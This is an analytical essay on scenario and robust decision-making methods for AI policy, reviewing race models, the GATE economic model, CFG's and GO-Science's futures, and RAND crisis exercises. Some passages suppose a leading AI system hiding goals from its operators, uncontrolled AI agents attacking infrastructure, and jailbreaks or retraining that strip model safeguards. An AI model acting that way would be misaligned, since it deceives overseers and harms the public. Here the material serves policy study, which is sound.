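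Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when the level of risk is unknown. This is the closest result to a robustness finding in these race models, but it holds only under some decision criteria. Rewards do no damage in the innovation or compliance zones. In the dilemma zone, sanctions generally suppress unsafe development at least as well, except where rewards are costly to give and much more valuable to receive. Choosing rewards therefore avoids regret over lost innovation but risks regret over disasters that sanctions would have prevented. If the aim is to minimize the maximum regret, the choice depends on which loss is larger, but the paper compares how often players are unsafe and doesn't calculate regret. Someone who fears disaster much more than delay could use the same results to argue for sanctions.

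A third policy may avoid this trade-off. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) summarises a policy that applies sanctions only where there is a voluntary commitment to safety. These sanctions greatly reduce unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone without over-regulating the innovation zone. This policy has the best claim to be low-regret among those in this family of models. An RDM study would next look for conditions under which it fails, such as when a leading developer refuses to commit or secretly breaks its promise.

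Later models add some of the other actors that Reddel wanted. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) simulates users who decide whether to adopt a product, partly on the advice of media that may or may not have investigated its developer. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users also choose how often to check an AI system's outputs, and weak punishment allows unsafe developers to persist or even dominate. Regulators in that model do not adapt, so it can show how developers respond to a given level of enforcement, but not how a government might change enforcement after an accident or under pressure from industry.

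### GATE, an economic model

*GATE* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, models how automation could affect the world economy. In the model, investment pays for chips and research, which increase the supply of "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of work tasks. This raises output, and some of the extra output is reinvested in AI.

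Anyone can change the assumptions in an online version. Users can vary how much computing power full automation requires, how quickly research improves chips and algorithms, how hard it is to expand chip production, and how easily human and AI work can replace each other. They can assume that all displaced workers move to other tasks or that all leave the workforce. They can also simulate limits on the size of training runs, taxes on hardware or subsidies for research, then compare the results side by side.

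This is exploratory modelling by hand. Epoch AI does not search systematically for futures in which a policy fails, and it applies no robustness criterion. An analyst could probably add both, because the tool returns results in real time and thousands of runs should be feasible. The measure of success would be a bigger problem, because the model assumes a benevolent planner who maximises the value of consumption over time, and it does not represent accidents or misuse. In the model, a limit on training runs can therefore slow growth but can't prevent any harm. If analysts tested such limits over 10,000 futures in GATE, they would look like a bad idea in almost all of them, whatever their merits in reality.

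In 2023, Reddel warned against basing a model of AI governance on standard climate economics, which assumes rational actors with perfect foresight and so leaves little room for surprise or panic. GATE's planner also has perfect foresight, unless the user switches on an optional feature. With that feature on, the planner starts with a complete list of hypotheses about how much computing power automation requires, gives each a probability, and discards those that events contradict. The planner can therefore learn, but its uncertainty isn't deep, because it has the full list and the probabilities from the start.

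Epoch AI acknowledges that the model leaves out competition between AI companies, so it cannot represent a company rushing a release because a rival is close behind. Han's models are mainly about this kind of race, but they don't include workers, chip factories or economic growth. A study of licensing would need elements of both, as well as some account of who suffers when AI causes harm.

### The 2026 proposal

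In a 2026 project proposal on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, the author reported seeing many broad strategic scenarios and probabilistic forecasts about AI, but still no computational exploratory modelling. The author also knew of nobody working on it for AI governance. The proposal suggests building a shared open-source model with the EMA Workbench, a software package for exploratory modelling, and perhaps setting up a consultancy to adapt the model for individual think tanks.

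The author also wants models of more specific decisions. At the operational level, a model might examine whether a government should buy chip-making machines in case an attack destroys the manufacturer's stock. At the tactical level, a think tank might prepare for a siege of Taiwan, in which it would have two days to give the right officials a plan suited to the incoming administration.

The author argues for using a computer because written scenarios can't cover enough combinations. The proposal lists three ways China might move against Taiwan and four things that might happen to the island's chip factories. It also lists three preparations that the United States may or may not have made, and asks whether the Dutch government would agree to restrict exports of chip-making machines. These few factors already give 192 combinations (3 × 4 × 8 × 2). But a computer can only run the combinations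 if someone has written rules for how each actor responds, and at the tactical level those rules concern particular officials who may not be in office yet. The author also warns that if think tanks share a model, they might all make the same mistake instead of different ones.

Researchers have also applied RDM to other contested technologies. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites a 2025 study that applied it to British state support for nuclear programmes. No similar study of AI policy seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. *Decision Engine for Modelling AI in Society* announces a sandbox for simulating policy, which could support such a study.

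### Whether the models only return their assumptions

Nobody has observed a race to advanced AI, so all these models rest on rules that the modellers had to invent. Running a model 10,000 times shows only what follows from its invented rules, but the large number of runs may make the results seem more credible than they are.

Han and colleagues reply that data on a new technology's effects arrive only after the technology is in wide use, when it may be too late to change course, so policymakers need models in the meantime. Reddel adds that everyone already relies on a mental model, and that writing it down as equations or code exposes gaps and contradictions. Running the model under different assumptions then shows which ones the conclusion depends on. The race model does this well for the risk of disaster. For example, two people who disagree about regulating a short race can use it to find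 out whether the reason is that one puts that risk at 20 percent and the other at 50.

Exploration is much worse at exposing assumptions that stay the same in every run. Han's innovation zone, for example, exists because the model counts payoffs per round. Unsafe teams finish sooner, so the same prize counts for s times as much. If the model counted the total payoff from a race instead, two unsafe teams in a short race would do worse than two safe ones at almost any level of risk. The innovation zone would practically vanish, along with the finding that enforcing safety there does harm. Counting per round makes sense if a prize is worth much more when it comes early, as a cure for a common disease would be. But Han and colleagues count this way in every run, whatever values they try for speed, risk and race length, so a reader can discover the choice only from the equations.

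Other fixed assumptions may matter just as much. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that existing models largely assume that the winner takes all, although several advanced AI systems may be able to coexist. *GATE* acknowledges that varying its inputs cannot fully address the deeper limitations of its structure. The ranges are also open to dispute. A reader commenting on *model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, Reddel's introduction to the methods, objects that any rule for leaving out implausible futures is arbitrary. Reddel calls the objection justified and suggests letting stakeholders help to choose. That may make the choice more legitimate, but stakeholders have no more experience of an AI race than the modellers do.

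The reply therefore only partly succeeds. Exploration makes assumptions visible when the analyst varies them. Exposing the others requires building a rival model with different rules or comparing the model with outside evidence.

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 338 people online to play companies in a two-player race, with the same 1.5-fold speed advantage and round payoffs as in Han's standard example. The maximum risk of losing everything was 10, 60 or 90 percent. The 2019 model puts a 60 percent risk in the dilemma zone and a 90 percent risk in the compliance zone, which implies much less unsafe play at 90 percent. The experiment found no significant difference between the two. Unlike the race in the model, the experimental race ended at a random time, but the result is a reason to doubt that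 real competitors respond to risk as sharply as simulated ones.

The players responded more to each other, and were more likely to choose unsafe development after a rival had done so or when they had fallen behind. Fernández Domingos and Han also found that players who started unsafe tended to choose unsafe development again later, so they built a new model with a fourth strategy, which starts unsafe and then copies the rival's previous move. Earlier race models often left this strategy out, but in one standard setting of the new model it dominates at a risk of 60 percent. A regulator would then have more reason to reduce the pressure to match rivals, for example by making each company's safety work visible to the others, and less reason to rely on raising the cost of an accident.

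These patterns come from analyses that the researchers had not planned, and online volunteers playing a game of about nine rounds may not behave like the heads of AI companies. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested frontier language models on the same game and on a version with more than two companies, and found that they followed more extreme strategies than people did. A simulation like Reddel's could therefore produce a different race, and perhaps a different robust policy, if it used language models as the agents instead of basing the agents on human players.

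## European and British policies tested against five AI futures

Reddel's full study remains a proposal, but he has since helped to test AI policies in a simpler way. He wrote *AI Preparedness*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), with Janků, Bogerd and other colleagues. The report proposes twenty policies for the European Union and its member states, and presents all of them as performing well in five different futures for AI. Seven CFG staff members judged how each policy would fare by comparing it with a written story of each future, without running a simulation.

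### How CFG built the five futures

The stories come from CFG's *The future of AI*, published in July 2025.

| Future | What happens | What Europe needs most |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Progress slows because good training data runs short and AI agents stay unreliable. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, spread widely. | Ways to put AI to use and limit its misuse |
| Big AI | Capabilities keep growing at the current pace, and a few companies dominate. | Alternatives to suppliers that could cut off access or raise prices |
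| Arms Race | The United States and China compete for strategic advantage, tighten export controls and neglect safety. | Room to avoid siding fully with either |
| Diplomacy | A serious incident, or credible evidence of catastrophic risk, pushes governments to negotiate safety standards and perhaps pauses. | Expertise to negotiate and to check compliance |
| Takeoff | AI systems fully automate their own research and development, and progress speeds up sharply. | Capacity that is already in place |

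CFG began with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI. It kept nine that were as independent of each other as possible and gave each a yes-or-no definition. Automated AI research counts as a yes if AI agents can speed up the whole research process at least threefold. An international safety agreement counts as a yes if at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, make binding rules that restrict the most powerful models. The nine factors allow 512 combinations, from which CFG discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or of little use to policymakers. It grouped the rest into about ten stories. A group of 20 experts commented on the drafts, and CFG finalized the content in April 2025. The final set has five main stories with two endings each. CFG considered assigning likelihoods but preferred to have policymakers think through every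 future.

An RDM study would keep unlikely combinations, but CFG dropped at least one that it did not consider unlikely, a future where powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It wanted a manageable number of scenarios and thought misuse was more relevant to policymakers. It also ruled out an escalating state race between the United States and China in which AI research is not automated, reasoning that governments would not give AI such priority without that automation. These are defensible ways to shorten the list, but a policy can still be rated robust even if it would do badly in one of the missing futures.

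### From forty options to twenty

CFG started with more than forty policy options, mainly from its scenario work and from *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how Europe should prepare for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks). Janků, Juijn and Reddel worked on both that paper and the new report. CFG therefore wrote the futures, helped to propose the policies and graded the results.

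The seven evaluators worked independently. CFG had them score every option from 1 to 3 on urgency, political tractability (feasibility in current politics) and difficulty of implementation. An urgency score of 3 means delay would make the option much less effective or close off later choices. Evaluators assessed robustness without a numerical scale, by noting the futures in which an option would be especially valuable and any in which it could backfire. They also stated their overall confidence in recommending each option and picked their ten favourites from the longlist.

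CFG flagged an option as potentially controversial, without excluding it, if at least three evaluators saw significant risks in particular futures or thought its value depended heavily on which future occurred. CFG then kept twenty options that did well across the futures, giving extra weight to those with high confidence and many top-ten votes.

| Aim | Very urgent | Urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Build economic capacity | Unify EU capital markets; hire AI experts into government at close to industry pay; create zones with fast permits for data centres | Set up agile research agencies; let AI products approved in one country be sold in all; prepare tax systems for job losses |
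| Defend digital sovereignty | Use AI to defend critical infrastructure against cyberattacks; fund research to protect AI models against misuse | Build high-security data centres; strengthen Europe's leverage in chip-making; invest in tools for public deliberation and in AI skills; reduce dependence on others for energy, materials and security; make European industries essential to AI supply chains |
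| Lead global governance | Fund basic AI safety science | Simplify digital regulation; cooperate with countries such as Britain, Canada and Japan; promote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI; create a "CERN for AI"; develop ways to verify international agreements; run joint scientific AI programmes |

The scorecards and the executive summary list the same six very urgent options. CFG's conclusion also counts six, but it replaces hiring experts and protecting models with digital regulation and chip-making, which have only the middle urgency score. None of the twenty options has the lowest score, so the three-point scale in effect divides them into two groups, and CFG is inconsistent about which options belong in the more urgent one.

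### Two options in all five futures

Capital-market reform is a general economic policy. CFG wants common insolvency laws, supervision and market rules, so that investors can move money across the EU without dealing with 27 national systems. European companies received only 6 percent of the world's venture capital for AI start-ups in 2023, and training a leading model already costs hundreds of millions.

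Research to protect models against misuse is specific to AI. It covers jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety rules, and the harder problem of open-weight models, whose safeguards anyone can cheaply remove by retraining. CFG judges the two options as follows:

| Future | Capital-market reform | Research to protect models |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Valuable for funding the use of AI, but less urgent | Critical, because open-weight models spread and misuse grows |
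| Big AI | Critical, because access to capital decides who can compete | Less urgent, because restrictions already limit open-weight models |
| Arms Race | Critical, for the same reason as in Big AI | Essential, because competitors neglect safety research |
| Diplomacy | Important, because it gives Europe capabilities to bring to negotiations | Useful for joint safety work |
| Takeoff | Essential for raising money quickly | Highly valuable for managing capable systems |

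The table gives reasonable support for adopting both policies, since the research matters most in Plateau, where capital-market reform is least urgent. The individual verdicts are less well supported.

Capital-market reform is "essential" in Takeoff only if it comes early enough. CFG says that Europe could not build economic capacity fast enough during a takeoff and must have it beforehand. Yet it gives the reform the lowest score for tractability and the highest for difficulty. Governments would have to agree on the new rules, investors would have to respond, and companies would have to use the money to build data centres, for which permits alone can take more than 48 months in Europe. CFG doesn't estimate how long these steps would take in total, or compare that lead time with the date of a possible takeoff.

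In Plateau, the reform has a possible cost that CFG's verdict omits. CFG also wants rules that let pension funds invest more in venture capital. They now invest 0.018 percent of their assets in it, compared with 1.9 percent for American funds. In CFG's "bright winter", one of Plateau's two endings, a huge training run disappoints in 2027, AI shares plunge and many start-ups fail. A pension fund that had just reached the American level could lose most of that investment. The loss would be less than 2 percent of its assets, so it probably doesn't overturn the verdict, but a stress test should record it.

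The research option has a more serious problem in Plateau's other ending, "decentralised mayhem". In it, an American company releases the weights of a powerful model with new safeguards designed to resist malicious retraining, the kind of safeguards CFG wants to fund. They hold for a few months, but by December 2027 a research collective has broken them without making the model less capable. By then nobody can recall the model, and hackers are soon using uncensored copies to attack shops, logistics networks and local governments.

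CFG admits that nobody may ever be able to fully prevent misuse of open-weight models, and calls the research high-risk and high-reward. By "critical", it therefore means that Europe would badly need the research to succeed, without saying how likely that is. A simulation would treat the need for the research and its chance of success as separate inputs, and show how the option performs when the research fails. The five futures also omit one with powerful open-weight models and little misuse, where the research would probably be worth least.

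### What CFG's claim of robustness covers

None of the hundred verdicts on twenty options in five futures describes an option as harmful. The weakest use phrases such as "less relevant", which CFG applies to the plan for making European industries essential partners, because a takeoff might bypass traditional industry. About half of the options get their weakest verdict in Plateau, so a minister who expects slow progress has less reason to act on them. The result might look different if more than one of the five futures had slow progress.

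When every option passes in every future, the futures are no help in choosing between them. They may have been more useful for screening out weak options earlier, when CFG cut the longlist by half. But CFG doesn't publish the rejected options or the individual scores, so readers cannot examine an option that failed.

CFG doesn't name a robustness criterion either. It requires each option to contribute meaningfully in several futures. This resembles robust satisficing without a defined threshold, and is weaker than requiring good performance in all five. The rule also doesn't compare an option with other uses of the same money. Suppose a government can afford only one of two options. Option A scores 3 out of 10 in all five futures, while option B scores 8 in four of them and 1 in the fifth. A is useful everywhere and has the better worst case, but A's regret is 5 in four futures, while B's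 never exceeds 2. CFG's rule would favour A for its steadiness, whereas minimising maximum regret would favour B.

An option that is useful in every future may still cost too much to be low-regret, and CFG gives no budgets for most of its options. It warns that reducing dependence on foreign energy, materials and security will probably keep European prices and inflation higher than in the United States or China. Europeans would face these higher prices in all five futures, including those in which nobody tries to exploit the dependence.

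Political feasibility also affected the choice. CFG says it prioritised "robust, tractable interventions" over those that are politically challenging or suit only one future. Of the 19 options with a published scorecard, five have the highest score for tractability, eleven the middle score and three the lowest. Capital-market reform is among those three, so a low score didn't rule an option out. Tractability matters because a policy that no government will adopt won't help in any future. But the scores reflect today's politics, and the Diplomacy future begins with an incident or warning that makes governments willing to consider measures they had previously refused, such as a pause in development. A list that favours what is feasible now will tend to leave out such measures, whereas an adaptive plan would have them ready and specify the trigger for using them.

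The extra weight for confidence and top-ten votes makes the result even harder to interpret. An evaluator might favour an option because it does well in all five futures, because it fits CFG's earlier work, or because it would be good for Europe whatever happens to AI. A preference based on any of these reasons counts towards the final list, so the published evidence doesn't show which options are robust and which are the ones seven colleagues liked best.

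The last motive, at least, is compatible with robustness. Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness and Enrico Letta's on the single market had already recommended several of the general reforms, for reasons that don't depend on how AI develops. If unified capital markets help European companies of every kind, they are likely to help in all five AI futures. That reform would then pass almost any test built from AI scenarios, and the case for it rests on the economic evidence. The scenarios are more useful for judging options such as research to protect models, whose value varies a lot between futures.

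### A package or a menu

CFG warns governments not to pick single items from the list, because partial implementation "doesn't deliver partial results". Some options depend on others. A CERN for AI, an international research institute modelled on the particle physics laboratory, would need computing power from the new data-centre zones. European companies can't become essential partners if fragmented markets drive them abroad before they grow.

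The evaluators, however, scored each option separately, and CFG acknowledges that the method does not capture how options affect each other. If the warning is right, the scores leave out something essential. For example, CFG rates Europe's leverage in chip-making most valuable in Arms Race and Big AI, where Europe could threaten to restrict the machines and components that chip-makers need. It also says the threat is not credible while other countries can retaliate by withholding energy, materials or military support. Reducing those dependencies is one of the three options rated least tractable. If that reform stalls, the leverage could be weak in the futures where Europe needs it most, and trying to use it could provoke retaliation that Europe cannot withstand.

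The warning also sets a very demanding condition. If each of the twenty options had an independent 90 percent chance of adoption, the chance of getting all twenty would be about 12 percent. Anyone who wants a robust strategy should therefore check how it performs when some parts are missing. Twenty options have over a million subsets, far too many for seven people to discuss, though a model could sample them. Without a model, CFG could at least mark which options need others. Hiring experts and funding safety science look useful by themselves, while the CERN for AI and the chip-making strategy clearly need other options to work.

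CFG doesn't follow its own warning strictly. It tells member states they can begin several options without waiting for the EU, and says that even partial progress on common approval rules, for instance in health care, could substantially strengthen Europe's position. This is more believable than the claim that partial implementation achieves nothing.

An option can also be a good idea but too small to change the outcome. In June 2026, the European Commission proposed a law to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Juijn welcomed its faster permits but feared it was "too little, too late", according to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*. The Commission expects the expansion to need €200 billion by 2036. Juijn said the large American cloud companies were spending that much in a single quarter of 2026.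 CFG's evaluators scored the idea of data-centre zones without specifying their size. An RDM study would test several sizes to find how large the programme must be to change the outcome.

CFG also acknowledges that the scores rest on expert judgment and are indicative rather than precise, that the list is not exhaustive, and that the assessments will need updating as AI changes. It promises to revise the report but doesn't say which signposts would prompt a revision or what would cause it to withdraw an option. The report therefore contains a scenario ensemble and tested policies, but no adaptive plan.

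### Britain's five scenarios

The British government has scenarios of its own. GO-Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026 with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. For the first version, in 2023, it took the extremes of five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations, removed the incoherent ones and had experts vote on the remaining 13. The new version has six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5, and five rewritten scenarios:

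- Slow Burn: progress slows, organisations give AI little autonomy, and it causes less disruption than people expected.
- Open Frontier: progress slows, but open-weight systems nearly catch up with the leading ones, and both businesses and attackers make heavy use of them.
- Augmented Growth: AI can do most tasks of a remote worker, people stay involved in most work, and allies agree on safety standards.
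- Transformation Economy: AI is equally capable but replaces many office workers, and most of the profits go abroad.
- Take-Off: AI outperforms experts at almost all cognitive tasks, and the leading system hides goals that conflict with those of its operators.

| | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
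| Wide access to AI | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Security | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Loss of jobs to AI | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Like CFG, GO-Science assigns no likelihoods to its scenarios. It also assumes that the British government adopts no new policy in any of them, so that departments can insert their own proposals and see what changes.

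GO-Science suggests three exercises. In backcasting, officials describe the future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In stress testing, they test a policy against all five scenarios and ask what would help or hinder it, who would gain or lose, and what they should start, stop or adapt now. In the third, they add a shock. For example, a government might rely on safety checks agreed with AI developers and then discover that nobody can evaluate a general-purpose system in all its uses. GO-Science also tells officials to ask what they would need to measure to know which future is approaching. These measures would serve as signposts, but GO-Science leaves departments to choose them and set any triggers.

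The scores help show where such a test would be weak. In Take-Off, capability and job losses are at their maximum while security and cooperation are at their minimum. If a plan to retrain workers fails there, officials can't tell whether the cause is the number of lost jobs, the unsafe AI systems or the international crisis. Scenario discovery separates such causes by comparing many runs, and six uncertainties with five levels each allow 15,625 combinations. A department could do a little of this by hand. For example, it could raise security in Take-Off from 1 to 4, leave the other scores unchanged and check whether the plan still fails. The two scenarios with a capability score of 3 already allow a partial comparison of this kind.

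None of the five scenarios combines high capability with low adoption. GO-Science acknowledges that this could happen, because laws, culture or organisational habits could slow the use of very capable systems. A policy designed for rapid adoption might waste money in that future, and testing it against the five scenarios would not reveal the problem.

GO-Science gives only one worked example of a department using its scenarios. The Department of Health and Social Care took three of the five new scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended them further into the future. It interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and others about whether the scenarios were credible and what they would mean for patients, staff and care services. The case study explains how the department adapted the scenarios, but does not include any policy that passed, failed or changed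 as a result.

The department assumed high AI capability because it wanted to know how the health system would use advanced AI, not whether such AI would exist. That is understandable, since even the lowest capability score means systems well beyond those of 2026. But leaving out the other two scenarios removed some of the most relevant tests. In Slow Burn, public opposition discourages the use of AI in health care, so a hospital that had planned to replace staff with AI might find that patients refuse it. In Open Frontier, frequent cyberattacks disrupt critical infrastructure.

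### CFG's verdicts in the British futures

The British scenarios can also be used to test CFG's options, and Open Frontier is the most revealing. CFG considers tax reform less urgent in Plateau because slow progress limits automation and keeps the tax base fairly stable. By GO-Science's measure, progress in Open Frontier is as slow as in Slow Burn, yet companies lay off many junior staff and some managers, and those who find new work often accept much lower wages, so income tax receipts could fall despite the slow progress.

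Europe's chip-making leverage might also matter more in Open Frontier than in Plateau, where CFG says it merely keeps strategic options open. Open Frontier combines slow progress with export controls and conflict in East Asia that restrict the supply of computing power. This is close to the combination of slow progress and intense rivalry that CFG ruled out as unrealistic. British officials and their experts found a version of it plausible enough to include, which shows how much judgments of plausibility depend on who makes them.

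The definition of slow progress has also changed. Plateau assumes that AI agents lose track during long workflows. According to GO-Science, the evaluation group METR found that leading models could complete software tasks of about 4 minutes with a 50% success rate in March 2024, and tasks of 12 hours at the same rate by February 2026. Slow Burn therefore has AI writing nearly all code and puts the slowdown after 2028. Plateau was written before most of this improvement, so the CFG evaluators' verdicts for that scenario most need review.

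### The Dutch exercise

The Clingendael Institute's *From Plausible Tomorrows to Prompt Action on AI* (2025), a smaller Dutch study, makes a claim about every future it considers without scoring any policies. It describes three futures for Dutch national security, looking three to five years ahead. In one, open-source AI spreads to governments and hostile groups alike. In another, AI agents disrupt every part of society. In the third, the world splits into blocs and Europe becomes more dependent on foreign technology. Clingendael based these futures on a workshop with experts in May 2025 and on two uncertainties: access to the latest AI and how widespread it becomes.

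Clingendael then estimated how each future would affect six Dutch security interests. The estimates rank the futures by harm, with European dependence the worst, but they don't rank policies. The seven recommendations come from a discussion of the threats and include licences for advanced drones and robots, independent checks on software updates for autonomous machines, and a minister for digital affairs who would publish yearly figures on computing capacity, skills and safety incidents. Those figures could serve as signposts, though Clingendael attaches no triggers to them.

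Clingendael calls long-term investment in strategic industries "the best possible defence across all Plausible Tomorrows". CFG recommends much the same, and their agreement is some evidence for the policy. But CFG found this option less relevant in Takeoff, and none of Clingendael's three futures centres on a takeoff. Clingendael also mentions but does not explore a future in which an AI bubble bursts. That would be an obvious test of heavy investment, and GO-Science includes a market correction in both of its slow scenarios.

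The two think tanks differ more on regulation. Clingendael wants Europe to oppose calls to pause the application of the EU's AI Act and to resist American pressure over its digital rules. CFG wants to simplify the same laws, partly so that foreign companies keep offering their best systems in Europe. A government could do some of both by applying the law on time while removing duplicate paperwork. Neither think tank tested the other's policy against its own scenarios, so the scenarios don't establish which policy is better where the two conflict.

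## RAND's crisis exercises and its strategy for an uncertain path to AGI

CFG's evaluators judged policies by reading about each future, while RAND has asked officials and analysts to role-play one. In its "Day After AGI" exercises, participants play the most senior American national security officials and have two hours to advise the President on a crisis involving advanced AI. Experts still dispute how to define AGI, or artificial general intelligence.

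RAND uses crisis exercises because its researchers expect AGI policy to develop through crises that demand a response. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) doubt that the United States will deal with AGI mainly by making policy in advance, because the effects could be very large and nobody can foresee their form. They want officials to have tools and plans ready when a crisis comes.

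By October 2025, RAND had run its crisis exercises 52 times, each time using one of nine scenarios, according to Rich Girven, a member of the team. The runs totaled more than 1,400 player hours, with about 13 players per run. Later reports cover exercises in Europe and 26 games about economic disruption.

### How an exercise works

Each exercise has 10 to 16 players and a facilitator who plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs the players, who discuss courses of action proposed by their imaginary staffs and recommend a response. In the second turn the crisis usually gets worse, and at the end the players look back at their earlier advice. Some groups also work backwards to what could have prevented the crisis. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that technology, politics and known security weaknesses are otherwise much as they are today.

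RAND designs each scenario as both an acute crisis and "a signpost on a path to a transformative AI future". The signpost has already appeared when play begins, and the players find out whether the government has prepared a response. RAND's analysts then list the issues that the players' advice depended on, the capabilities the players wanted, and the "playbooks" (plans written in advance) they wished they had.

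### Three crises

| | Two Moonshots | Robot Insurgency | Viral Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report published | October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| Runs | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Crisis | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then announces that it has crossed the threshold and asks for government support. | A cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, officials learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out and are spreading worldwide. | A virus created with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. States and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. |
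| Main capabilities wanted | Understanding of frontier AI at home and abroad, and a framework for working with AI companies | Quick analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, resilient infrastructure, a response plan | Biological surveillance and early warning |

Players in Two Moonshots first had to decide whom to believe, because they could not check the technical claims behind China's timetable and the company's announcement. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) traces much of the later disagreement to the idea of a first-mover advantage, meaning a lasting lead for whoever reaches AGI first. Players who expected such an advantage favoured aggressive action, even if it bypassed normal government procedures. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to slow China's progress or speed up America's. Those who worried more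 about threats to humanity would have given up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. The groups also discussed more investment, looser energy rules and access to classified data for AI companies.

In Robot Insurgency, the players' advice depended on who they thought was behind the attack. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI agent, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the agent spread. The first response conflicted with the other two, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

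The players therefore also looked for "no-regret" responses that would make sense whoever had attacked. They proposed hardening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. This is a small, informal robustness test in which each possible attacker represents a different future. But it leaves out the downsides of each response. The players asked for estimates of the economic and social side effects of emergency measures, which they didn't have. Drawing up plans is easier to justify as low-regret than isolating a data centre, which could cut off hospitals and banks that depend on it.

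All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines selectively and doubted that the government could do it. Some players suggested building physical switches into the machines, while others raised concerns about security and civil rights. Two groups argued over what to ask of the public. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, and others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

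By the second turn, many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the AI agents had spread so far. They wanted secure communications, backups for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to Beijing. Most of these take far longer to set up than the week between the two turns, so the government would need them in place before the first attack.

Viral Uplift involved 119 participants. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, report that participants disagreed about whether AI only amplifies biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and about whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people who might misuse them. They also debated when to escalate, and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security. According to an unsigned third-party summary of the same title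 by ThinkTankWeekly (2026), the exercises suggested that containing advanced AI capabilities was probably infeasible, and players prioritized medical countermeasures, partnerships with companies and threat detection.

### Recommendations that recur

Players in all three scenarios wanted the government to be able to find out quickly what AI systems can do and who has them. They needed this to check claims about AGI in Two Moonshots, to identify and study the attacker in Robot Insurgency, and to monitor the spread of dangerous capabilities in Viral Uplift. Closer working arrangements with AI companies also came up in Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency, and in Viral Uplift if the third-party summary is right.

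European officials asked for much the same in exercises about a different crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which criminals exploit an AI model that the players' government has funded. The players had no independent way to assess the model, so they had to rely on its developer. Their priorities included public capacity to evaluate AI risks and a structured flow of information from developers.

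Other recommendations depend on the scenario. Disabling robots would not help against a virus, and looser energy rules would not help against a cyberattack. Some measures could help in one crisis and hurt in another. Giving AI companies classified data might speed up American research in Two Moonshots, but in Robot Insurgency an escaped AI agent could do more damage if it had obtained such data. Biological surveillance is recommended in only one of the three scenarios, but it would also be useful in a natural pandemic, so its value can't be judged only by how many AI crises it recurs in.

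The players' repeated requests for more technical information are also weaker evidence than they seem, because all these scenarios put officials in a crisis without the technical information they need. If RAND wrote a scenario in which everyone understood the technology and disagreed only about what to do with it, players might give technical analysis a much lower priority.

### The Federation of American Scientists' list

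The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, reached a similar list through discussion instead of role-play. In September 2025 it brought about 80 people to the US Capitol, including two members of Congress and experts from RAND. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI, partnered with FAS and funded the event. Participants disagreed widely about when AGI might arrive, and many concluded that the government should concentrate on "no-regrets" actions, which improve preparedness without requiring a confident forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks*, which FAS published in January 2026, sets out six options for discussion, which participants did not necessarily endorse.

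| FAS option | Closest match in RAND's exercises |
|---|---|
| Define advanced AI by what it can do, and choose signposts for dangerous capabilities | A way to judge claims about AGI (Two Moonshots) |
| Build the government's own capacity to test AI systems, and set safety standards | Quick analysis of AI systems (all three, in different forms) |
| Plan and hold wargames for misuse, loss of control and escalation | A response plan written before the crisis (Robot Insurgency) |
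| Exchange information regularly with leading AI developers | A framework for working with AI companies (Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency) |
| Create a coordination hub modelled on the National Counterterrorism Center | No close match |
| Coordinate with allies | Plans for rapid international cooperation, including with China (Robot Insurgency) |

The main difference is that none of the six FAS options involves hardening infrastructure, which was a priority in Robot Insurgency. FAS's participants also doubted the case for a "Manhattan Project for AI", because private companies in many countries do most of the work on AI. Some Two Moonshots players were more willing to have the government speed up development.

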